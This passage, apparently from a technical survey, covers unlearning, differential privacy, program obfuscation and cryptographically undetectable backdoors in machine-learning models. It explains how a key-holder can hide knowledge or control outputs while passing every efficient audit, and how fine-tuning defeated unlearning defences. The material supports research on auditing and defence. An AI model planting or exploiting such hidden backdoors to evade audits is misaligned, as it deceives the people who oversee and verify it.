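Usefulness also explains why the result does not apply to encryption. A cipher distinguishes the recipient, who has a key, from the eavesdropper, who should learn nothing useful. Even someone who knows the message cannot predict the ciphertext, and so cannot construct a clue that depends on it. With a public database, the intended user and the adversary may be the same person.

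### No free lunch

In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a simpler result, the *no free lunch* theorem. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2012), the theorem shows that one cannot guarantee both privacy and any utility without assumptions about how the data arose and what an adversary knows.

Two tables described in Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish* can illustrate the idea. The secret is whether Bob's record is in a hospital's data. One table contains Bob's record and no cancer patients, while the other contains the records of 10,000 cancer patients but not Bob's. Suppose an attacker believes the real table is equally likely to be either one, and the hospital publishes a noisy count of cancer patients. If the count falls on the correct side of 5,000 at least 95 percent of the time for either table, the attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether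 Bob is in the data rises from 50 percent to at least 95 percent.

The hospital could protect Bob from this attacker only by publishing almost the same thing whether it had zero cancer patients or 10,000. The argument doesn't need an extractor or a specially written clue, because the attacker's beliefs already link the secret to the published number.

### The retreat to differential privacy

Terry Gross's height can leak even if her record is not in the database. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced Dalenius's goal with a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the release. A randomised procedure is *ε-differentially private* if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one person's record are (ε,0)-indistinguishable, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

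This limit holds whatever the attacker knows and however much computation they have. But it does little to hide facts about the population, such as the average height. Suppose the database contains 10,000 Lithuanian women with heights between 120 and 220 centimetres. Changing one record moves the average by at most 0.01 centimetres, so random noise with an average size of one millimetre is enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Anyone with the clue can still work out Terry Gross's height to within about a millimetre.

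The same applies to medical research. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of the first Cancer Prevention Study, which linked smoking to cancer. Anyone who knows of this link and sees a millennial chain-smoking can infer that the smoker has a high risk of lung cancer, even though the smoker did not take part in the study. This inference is a failure under Dalenius's goal but a legitimate scientific finding under differential privacy.

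*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) formally compares what an attacker believes after seeing the real release with what the same attacker would believe if one person's data had not been used. ε-differential privacy limits the difference between the two beliefs to $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability that the attacker assigns to any statement differs between the two cases by at most about 10.5 percentage points.

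Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy requires assumptions about the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) resolves much of the dispute by separating two claims. The first, that one person's participation has little effect on an attacker's beliefs, needs no assumptions. The second is that the attacker's beliefs after the release are close to their beliefs before it, which does require assumptions, such as that people's records are independent. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes an alternative assumption, that the attacker already knows everyone else's record and so can learn only from the target's own data.

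### From databases to models

Dwork and Naor's theorem is about databases, and applying it to language models is an inference. A small case can be proved directly, however. Number twelve cities from 0 to 11, and let a computer draw birth cities $T$ for Anna and $B$ for Ben independently. A developer trains a model on Ben's city and on nothing about Anna. Someone then publishes the clue $z=(T-B)\bmod 12$. If $W$ is everything in the model,

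$$I(T;W)=0,\qquad I(T;z)=0,\qquad I(T;W,z)=\log_2 12\approx 3.58\text{ bits}.$$

The model meets the strictest definition of absence, and the clue alone doesn't improve on a 1 in 12 chance of guessing Anna's city. But someone who has both the model and the clue can name the city with certainty. The developer could prevent this only by also removing Ben's city, which the model is supposed to know. In practice, a clue would look more ordinary, such as a remark that Anna and Ben come from the same town.

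The assumption of usefulness carries over to models, because a model worth using answers questions whose answers its users could not have predicted. But for the attack to give an advantage over having no model, these answers must also be hard to get elsewhere. If Ben's birth city is in an online encyclopedia, people can use the clue without the model. Dwork and Smith likewise assume that nobody can feasibly learn the average heights any other way.

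The assumption about a breach fits a target drawn at random, such as an invented person's birth city. It fits a fixed fact only from the viewpoint of someone uncertain about it. It fits a broad skill less well, because there may be no short string for a program to check.

Anyone with a model's weights could also act as the clue writer, since they can find out how the model will answer. But for dangerous knowledge, an encrypted clue is not much of a threat, because a person who knows how to make a weapon and wants others to know can simply tell them. A more realistic concern is someone who has part of the knowledge and uses the model to get the rest.

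Differential privacy depends on the individual record, which has no good counterpart when the target is a subject such as explosives chemistry. The guarantee is weak for a large set of documents, just as it is for a large group of people who ask for deletion. If 1,000 documents cover the subject and $\varepsilon=0.1$ for each, removing them all may change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{100}$. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many documents have in common, and that includes most of the knowledge that is dangerous.

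### Facts rebuilt from retained facts

Sometimes an extractor needs no auxiliary information because the model's remaining knowledge implies the target. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) covers this case by defining *deep unlearning* relative to a fixed set of logical rules. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of facts in the model before unlearning and $U$ the set of facts removed. The model has deeply unlearned a fact if the rules cannot derive that fact from $\mathcal{K}\setminus U$.

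Real inferences are often less certain than logical rules. A different paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines unlearning relative to a judge that rates how strongly the retained facts support the target. Wei, Niu and colleagues selected 200 facts known to each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to remove them. They then asked another language model, o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how well it could infer each target from related facts that the unlearned model still accepted.

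In one case, a model no longer confidently affirmed that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two, although they make it plausible rather than certain.

In most settings, taking related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 percent. Some of the largest percentages are misleading because the method had hardly worked to begin with. One score fell by 108 percent, but only from 0.037 to −0.003, on a scale where 1 means the judge can no longer infer any target. The judge was told to use only the facts supplied, so the test measures what someone with no relevant knowledge of their own could infer from the model.

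Removing the related facts as well can do a lot of damage. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on relationships in the Harry Potter books. After a model is made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both, from which the sibling relationship can be inferred. The study searched the model for such chains of facts and compared removing the target alone, the target and every supporting fact found, and the target and a *minimum cut*. A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, where a fact's weight increases with the model's confidence in it.

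The table covers 100 targets and one unlearning method, NPO combined with training on data to be retained. The first score for each model measures how far the chains have been broken, where 1 means all are broken. The second measures what share of answers about nearby, unrelated facts stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen, chains broken | Qwen, nearby answers kept | Gemma, chains broken | Gemma, nearby answers kept |
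|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The minimum cut was a good compromise for Qwen but left many chains usable in Gemma. It can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference graph built from the books contained 2,794 that were part of the model's knowledge. Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

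Even a complete cut would be vulnerable to auxiliary information. Suppose a cut removes from the model the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father but leaves the fact that he is Ron's. A user who knows who Ginny's father is can ask the model for Arthur's children and conclude that Ron is her brother, though neither the user's fact nor the model connects Ron with Ginny on its own. A cut removes as few facts as possible from each chain, so an extractor may need to supply only one missing fact.

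Filtering the training data faces a similar problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that language models can infer a fact from hints scattered across many training documents, even if no document states it. In one test, a model trained on such hints could identify an unnamed city as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also put missing knowledge into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and argues that it undermines unlearning as a way to control how people use models. In the paper's example, a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, but the model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them to reason about other animals, such as zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it.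 Retraining without the word "tiger" would not prevent this, since the retrained model would also understand the description.

Shumailov and colleagues made a conceptual argument without experiments. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues tested a more direct form of it on models whose training data had been filtered to remove text about biological threats. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking did not. However, no defence withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

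The test overstates how much such a model would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so that person wouldn't need the model. They make a similar point about search tools, which an attacker could use directly. In the tiger example, by contrast, the user supplies a definition and the model contributes knowledge and reasoning that the user may lack. How much the model helps depends on how much work remains after the user has written the prompt.

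Developers may want models to use supplied knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) studies how unlearning affects a model's ability to use forgotten knowledge when the prompt contains it. A definition that counted knowledge in the prompt as knowledge in the model would rule out the behaviour these developers want.

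### What a developer can promise instead

One reply to the impossibility results is to state which auxiliary information a guarantee covers. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework, *Pufferfish*, requires an expert to list the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the attackers' possible beliefs. For every listed pair $s_i, s_j$, every belief $\theta$ that gives both a chance of being true, and every output $\omega$ of the release procedure $M$, it requires

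$$\Pr[M=\omega\mid s_i,\theta]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M=\omega\mid s_j,\theta],$$

and the same with the two secrets exchanged. The attacker's odds between the two secrets can then change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The list of pairs can be selective. A hospital could hide whether Bob has cancer or AIDS but allow people to learn that he is ill.

For Anna's birth city, the pairs would be all pairs of cities. The model contains nothing about Anna, so the guarantee holds perfectly for attackers who know her country but nothing that links her to Ben. It fails completely if the list of attackers' beliefs includes that of someone who knows the difference between the numbers for Anna's and Ben's cities. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a definition is bad if it covers only one belief or leaves out reasonable ones. An auditor would therefore need to check the list as carefully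 as the model, and for a general-purpose model nobody can foresee everything that users might know.

Another option is to measure how much a model adds to particular auxiliary information. For a clue $z$ and a stated class of extractors, the advantage over having no model is

$$a(z)=\max_E\Pr[E(M,z)=T]-\max_{E_0}\Pr[E_0(z)=T],$$

where $E$ can use the model and $E_0$ cannot. With no clue about Anna, the advantage is zero. It is also zero if the clue names her city, since the model is then unnecessary. With the clue that links her to Ben, it is 91.7 percentage points. A developer can promise a small advantage for the clues that it has tested or analysed, but the Anna example shows that a promise covering every clue can fail even when the model contains nothing about the target.

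In practice, this means comparing people with the model to people without it, and giving both groups the same documents and search tools. If the second group lacked those tools, they might fail at things anyone could look up, and the model would seem more dangerous than it is.

A guarantee relative to a reference model can cover every clue, as the simulation template does, because the simulator also gets the reference model. If the reference model also contains Ben's city, anyone who has that model can decode the clue about Anna, so the released model adds nothing. But if only the released model contains Ben's city, the same clue again gives a 91.7-point advantage. The guarantee therefore requires the two models to match on more than the target, since any other unpredictable fact that only the released model contains could serve as a key.

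## Secrets hidden in code: obfuscation and undetectable backdoors

Cryptography limits what an auditor can establish, whether by querying a model or by reading its weights. Some programs contain a secret that anyone with the code can extract, but that no feasible number of queries would reveal. Others contain a secret that only someone with a key can find by reading the code.

### An ideal disguise for programs

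To *obfuscate* a program is to rewrite it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of why someone might want this. Suppose Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break RSA encryption, without revealing the method. With perfect obfuscation, Bob could use the program but never extract the method.

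Their definition of perfect obfuscation follows the real-and-ideal method. An extractor $E$ receives the obfuscated code $O(P)$ of a program $P$, while a simulator $S$ can only query $P$. The method $O$ is a *virtual black-box* obfuscator if for every efficient $E$ there is an efficient $S$ such that, for every program $P$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[E(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(|P|).$$

The right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the program's length.

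The extractor may output only a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. If it could output anything, the definition would fail, because an extractor could output the code it received, while a simulator that can only query the program usually can't write another program that does the same thing. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the definition to make their negative result as strong as possible.

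A developer could use such an obfuscator on a model before publishing the weights. People with the weights could then efficiently learn only what they could have learned by querying the model, so an audit by queries would be enough. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all programs.

### Running one program on another

Their proof uses two secrets, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which we can take to be random strings of 128 bits. One program outputs $\beta$ only on the input $\alpha$. The other takes the code of any program $P$ and tests whether $P$ does so:

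$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $Z$ be a program that always outputs 0. The task is to tell whether one has been given $C$ and $D$ or $Z$ and $D$.

Someone who has the code can do this easily, without understanding either program. They run $D$ on the other program and get 1 for $C$ and 0 for $Z$, apart from a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance that $\beta$ is zero. Obfuscation makes no difference, because an obfuscated $C$ still outputs $\beta$ on $\alpha$ and an obfuscated $D$ still tests for it.

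Someone who can only send queries has no code for $C$ to give to $D$. They can try inputs on $C$ in the hope of hitting $\alpha$, or write programs of their own for $D$ in the hope that one outputs $\beta$ on $\alpha$. Until an attempt succeeds, every answer is 0, so failed attempts give almost no help in choosing the next one. The chance that any of $2^{40}$ attempts (about a trillion) succeeds is at most

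$$2^{40}\cdot 2^{-128}=2^{-88},$$

or about 1 in $3\times10^{26}$.

A simulator that makes $2^{40}$ queries therefore outputs 1 with almost the same probability in both cases, while the extractor's probability changes from 1 to nearly 0. In at least one case, the simulator's probability differs from the extractor's by almost one half, which is not negligible, so no obfuscator can satisfy the definition for pairs of programs.

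To get the same result for a single program, Barak and colleagues join the two with an extra input bit:

$$F(0,x)=C(x),\qquad F(1,x)=D(x).$$

Someone with the code of $F$, obfuscated or not, can split it into its halves and run one on the other.

This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length. Logical circuits and many neural networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, and an obfuscated $C$ may be too large to fit into $D$. Barak and colleagues get around this by redesigning $D$ so that people can work through $C$ one operation at a time. The new $D$ contains an encryption key and does three things:

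- It gives out the bits of $\alpha$ in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, such as AND, and returns the result in encrypted form.
- It reveals $\alpha$ to anyone who submits encrypted bits that decrypt to $\beta$.

Someone with the code of $C$ can carry out its operations on the encrypted bits of $\alpha$ without knowing what those bits are. This gives them an encrypted $\beta$, which they can submit to receive $\alpha$. Someone who can only query $C$ can't do this because they can't see its operations.

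The proof of the circuit version assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone with an efficient obfuscator could use it to build a one-way function, so if one-way functions don't exist, efficient obfuscators don't either, and the result still holds.

### Why audits by query don't cover the weights

Barak and colleagues add a third program to the proof to create a target that is absent for one class of extractors and present for another. On the input $\alpha$, this program outputs a random string $\gamma$ and the code of $D$. Efficient extractors that can only send queries cannot distinguish $\gamma$ from fresh random bits. But an extractor that has *any* program computing the same function can quickly reconstruct the entire original code, including $\gamma$. Rewriting the program therefore cannot protect $\gamma$, however much time the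 developer spends on it.

Showing that knowledge is absent for someone who can only query a model therefore doesn't show, in general, that it is absent for someone who holds the weights. The result applies to neural networks because they can compute anything that a logical circuit can, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, Barak and colleagues also proved it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose units check whether enough of their inputs are on, much as early artificial neurons did. The result still holds if the obfuscated program can make occasional errors, provided that the chance of an error is small for every input.

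If people can reconstruct a function exactly from queries, they learn nothing more about it from its code. For example, 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to find all the coefficients of a linear function of 1,000 numbers. Obfuscation may also be possible for limited types of program. Barak and colleagues mention existing methods that in some sense obfuscate programs that respond to just one secret input, such as password checks.

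The counterexample is contrived and does not show that any particular language model's weights reveal more than its answers. Kaleem's experiments are better evidence of that, because probes detected suppressed knowledge far better than questions did. The theorem also shows that no general-purpose obfuscation method can eliminate such differences.

### Hiding which program someone started with

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one the developer obfuscated:

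$$\bigl|\Pr[E(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[E(O(C_2))=1]\bigr|\le\mathrm{negl}(|C_1|).$$

An obfuscator with unlimited computing time can easily do this by listing all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputting the first one that computes the same function. Both programs then yield the same obfuscated circuit.

An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator $O$ would hide at least as much as any other obfuscator $O'$. If a developer applied $O'$ to a program $C$ and then applied $O$, the result would keep whatever secrets $O'$ protects. Since $O'(C)$ computes the same function as $C$, the developer could instead pad $C$ to the length of $O'(C)$ and apply only $O$. No efficient reader could distinguish the two results, so applying $O'$ first is unnecessary.

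Suppose one program contains an invented person's birth city in a line that never affects its output, and another has zeros in its place. After indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody can efficiently determine which program the developer started with. But if a secret prompt makes the first program print the city, the two programs compute different functions, and the definition does not directly guarantee anything.

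In 2010, Barak and colleagues saw only very slight hope of achieving this goal. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that cryptographers now believe such obfuscation exists, under well-founded assumptions, but that it is still far from practical.

Hiding a target in a model doesn't require obfuscating the whole model. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced LEACE, remark that a representation could encode a concept cryptographically. Every feasible probe, linear or not, would then fail, but someone with the key could still read the concept.

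### Undetectable backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone control a model's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model and finds that it is as accurate as promised.

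A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proven guarantees depend on the tester's access to the model.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights (*random Fourier features*) | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
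| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random *ReLU* units, which replace negative values with zero | Finding a *planted clique* is hard on average |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical lattice problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. The planted-clique problem is to find a group of nodes, all connected to each other, that someone has hidden in an otherwise random network.

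The theorem about queries is very general. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even for people who can read the backdoored model's code, although the code may show them that a backdoor exists. Under the theorems about weights, even these readers can't efficiently detect the backdoor, but those theorems cover only simple networks in which training adjusts the output layer, not the language models that developers release today.

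These theorems limit every efficient audit, including future ones. If an efficient audit passes 99 percent of honestly trained models, it must also pass at least 99 percent of backdoored ones, minus a negligible amount. Otherwise the audit could distinguish the two, which the theorems rule out. A stricter audit would reject more backdoored models, but it would reject honest ones at nearly the same rate.

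Further training may not extract hidden knowledge either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that adding one layer can turn any network into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. If a test counted the gradient steps needed to relearn something, the count for such a network would be infinite, regardless of what it knew. The theorem doesn't rule out that a person reading the weights could notice the change, and other ways of altering the weights might still extract the knowledge.

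### From controlling outputs to hiding knowledge

The backdoor theorems concern control over a classifier's output, and applying them to stored knowledge is an inference. For queries the inference is easy, since the program $C$ already outputs its secret only to someone who has the right password. For weights, a password encrypted with a good public-key scheme is a simple example, though a reader might notice that the weights contain something encrypted. In either case, with $\kappa$ for the key, $b$ for the baseline and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, the model can satisfy

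$$\Pr[E(M)=T]\le b+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every efficient } E \text{ without } \kappa,\qquad \Pr[E(M,\kappa)=T]\approx 1 .$$

A model can therefore pass every efficient test run by people without the key, while someone with the key can still use what is hidden. Under the simulation template, this correctly counts as a leak if the auxiliary information may include the key. The key would be useless with an independently trained reference model, so a simulator couldn't match what the key-holder gets from $M$. But an auditor without the key can't run that comparison.

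An undetectable backdoor also does not necessarily give its owner a power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 lattice-based result, an outsider without the key can efficiently achieve an even stronger effect than the key-holder.

Their own theorem addresses this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Someone with the key can alter any input while barely changing the output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find pairs of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

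In this case, even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the tester's advantage in telling them apart is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the key-holder's advantage over other people grows like $2^{n/m}$, leaving out smaller factors. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, these expressions are 0.1 and $2^{100}$. An advantage of 0.1 is not negligible, so "undetectable" here means only that detection is unreliable.

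An extractor with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility, so the key-holder has an advantage only over people with limited computing power. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing where one family of these pairs lies.

### Does ordinary training hide knowledge in this way?

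All these theorems assume a trainer who deliberately tampers with the model or the random numbers used in training. They do not show that ordinary training, or an honest attempt at unlearning, hides knowledge cryptographically. Bogdanov and colleagues note that most cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which neural networks do not easily express or learn from noisy data.

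Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what training can hide. The attacker can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. They choose a secret condition, label each example by whether it meets the condition, and train the model to misbehave on inputs that meet it. This works only if the training procedure can learn the condition from the labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

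If the attacker's model misses at most 2 percent of the inputs that meet the condition and reacts to at most 1 percent of the others, the defender's reconstruction is wrong on at most 2 percent of inputs. If a condition is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't train it into the model through labels either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together as the number of examples grew. When learning the condition required solving a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance. Known cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because their makers write the secret into the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training.

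The defender in this proof needs examples that meet the condition, and even full access to the weights may not supply them. For instance, a fixed 128-bit password is easy to learn from texts that contain it, but a defender who has never seen such a text can't learn it that way. The result shows that, given enough examples, finding the rule is no harder than training it into the model. It doesn't guarantee that a defender can find every password-protected fact in a model trained on ordinary data.

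### Removing what nobody can find

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them. Its methods calculate the answer to a question from a model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

A small example shows the principle. Suppose a model should compute $f(x)=5x \bmod 101$, but an attacker has made it give wrong answers on 10 of the 101 possible inputs, including $x=7$. Instead of asking about 7, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

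$$f(7)=f(7+u)-f(u) \pmod{101}.$$

With $u=20$, the model outputs 34 for input 27 and 100 for input 20. The difference is $-66$, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct answer. Each input alone is equally likely to be any of the 101 possible inputs, so the model's output for it is wrong less than 10 percent of the time. The calculation is therefore right at least 80 percent of the time, wherever the attacker put the errors. Repeating it with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

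Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. For this last kind of function, their method produces a whole new model whose probability distribution is almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. All the methods need only queries, and they make assumptions about the correct answers but not about how the attacker built the model.

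Facts such as birth cities don't have this structure, because nobody can calculate Anna's birth city from the birth cities of randomly chosen people. And if a developer only wraps a model in a correction procedure, anyone with the weights can bypass the procedure.

Distillation may be more useful for knowledge that only a key can bring out. Suppose a developer trains a new model using only a suspect model's answers to ordinary queries. If the backdoor is undetectable by queries, the training data will almost certainly contain no input on which the suspect model differs from a clean one. The student is then indistinguishable from one trained to imitate the clean model, so the secret stays out of the student for the same reason that an audit by queries would miss it. This is inferred from the theorem and has not been tested as a defence, and it does not remove knowledge that the clean model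 also has.

A simpler defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this prevents small changes to the input from having a large effect. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

### Auditing the training process

A developer can avoid the limits on testing a finished model by proving how they trained it. Cryptographic methods can convince someone that a computation followed a given procedure on given data. If the proof shows that nothing in the training depended on a secret, nobody has to search the weights for one.

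The proof must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' theorems about weights apply even if the developer runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, because it can still choose the initial random numbers dishonestly. The researchers suggest letting the auditor supply the random numbers, having the developer prove that it sampled them correctly, or generating them jointly on several servers, at least one of which is honest.

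Such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The approach works best when the client specifies the whole procedure and pays only for computing power. If the developer contributes expertise and chooses the data and methods, an auditor has to check those choices as well, because a proof that the developer followed a procedure is of little use if the procedure was designed to hide something.

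### How secure the assumptions are

The backdoor theorems are conditional, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, and whether it is remains one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The theorem about queries needs only that some one-way function exists, so breaking a particular cryptographic scheme does not refute it. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack, developed with an AI model, that recovers the secret keys of HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme, but this gives no reason to doubt that other one-way functions exist.

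The theorem about random Fourier features depends on a more specific assumption, that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. In August 2026, a draft paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, which could have undermined that assumption. The claim appears to be wrong, according to a note on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

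Anthropic released four more papers on lattices at the end of November. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of them describes a new quantum attack on two encryption standards that use lattices with a special structure. The attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. A review group of cryptographers found no new attack for ordinary computers, and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. The backdoor theorem relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so this attack does not affect it. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. None of this work concerns the planted-clique problem, on which the theorem about ReLU networks depends.

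*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, reports that the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't name the affected schemes, but they say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also urge a faster move to those standards, so a developer should be cautious about claiming that a secret encrypted with an older scheme, such as RSA, cannot be recovered.

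If a backdoor's hardness assumption proved false, auditors might be able to detect the backdoor. The same discovery would help attackers recover a secret encrypted in published weights. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the secret stays safe only as long as nobody can break the encryption.
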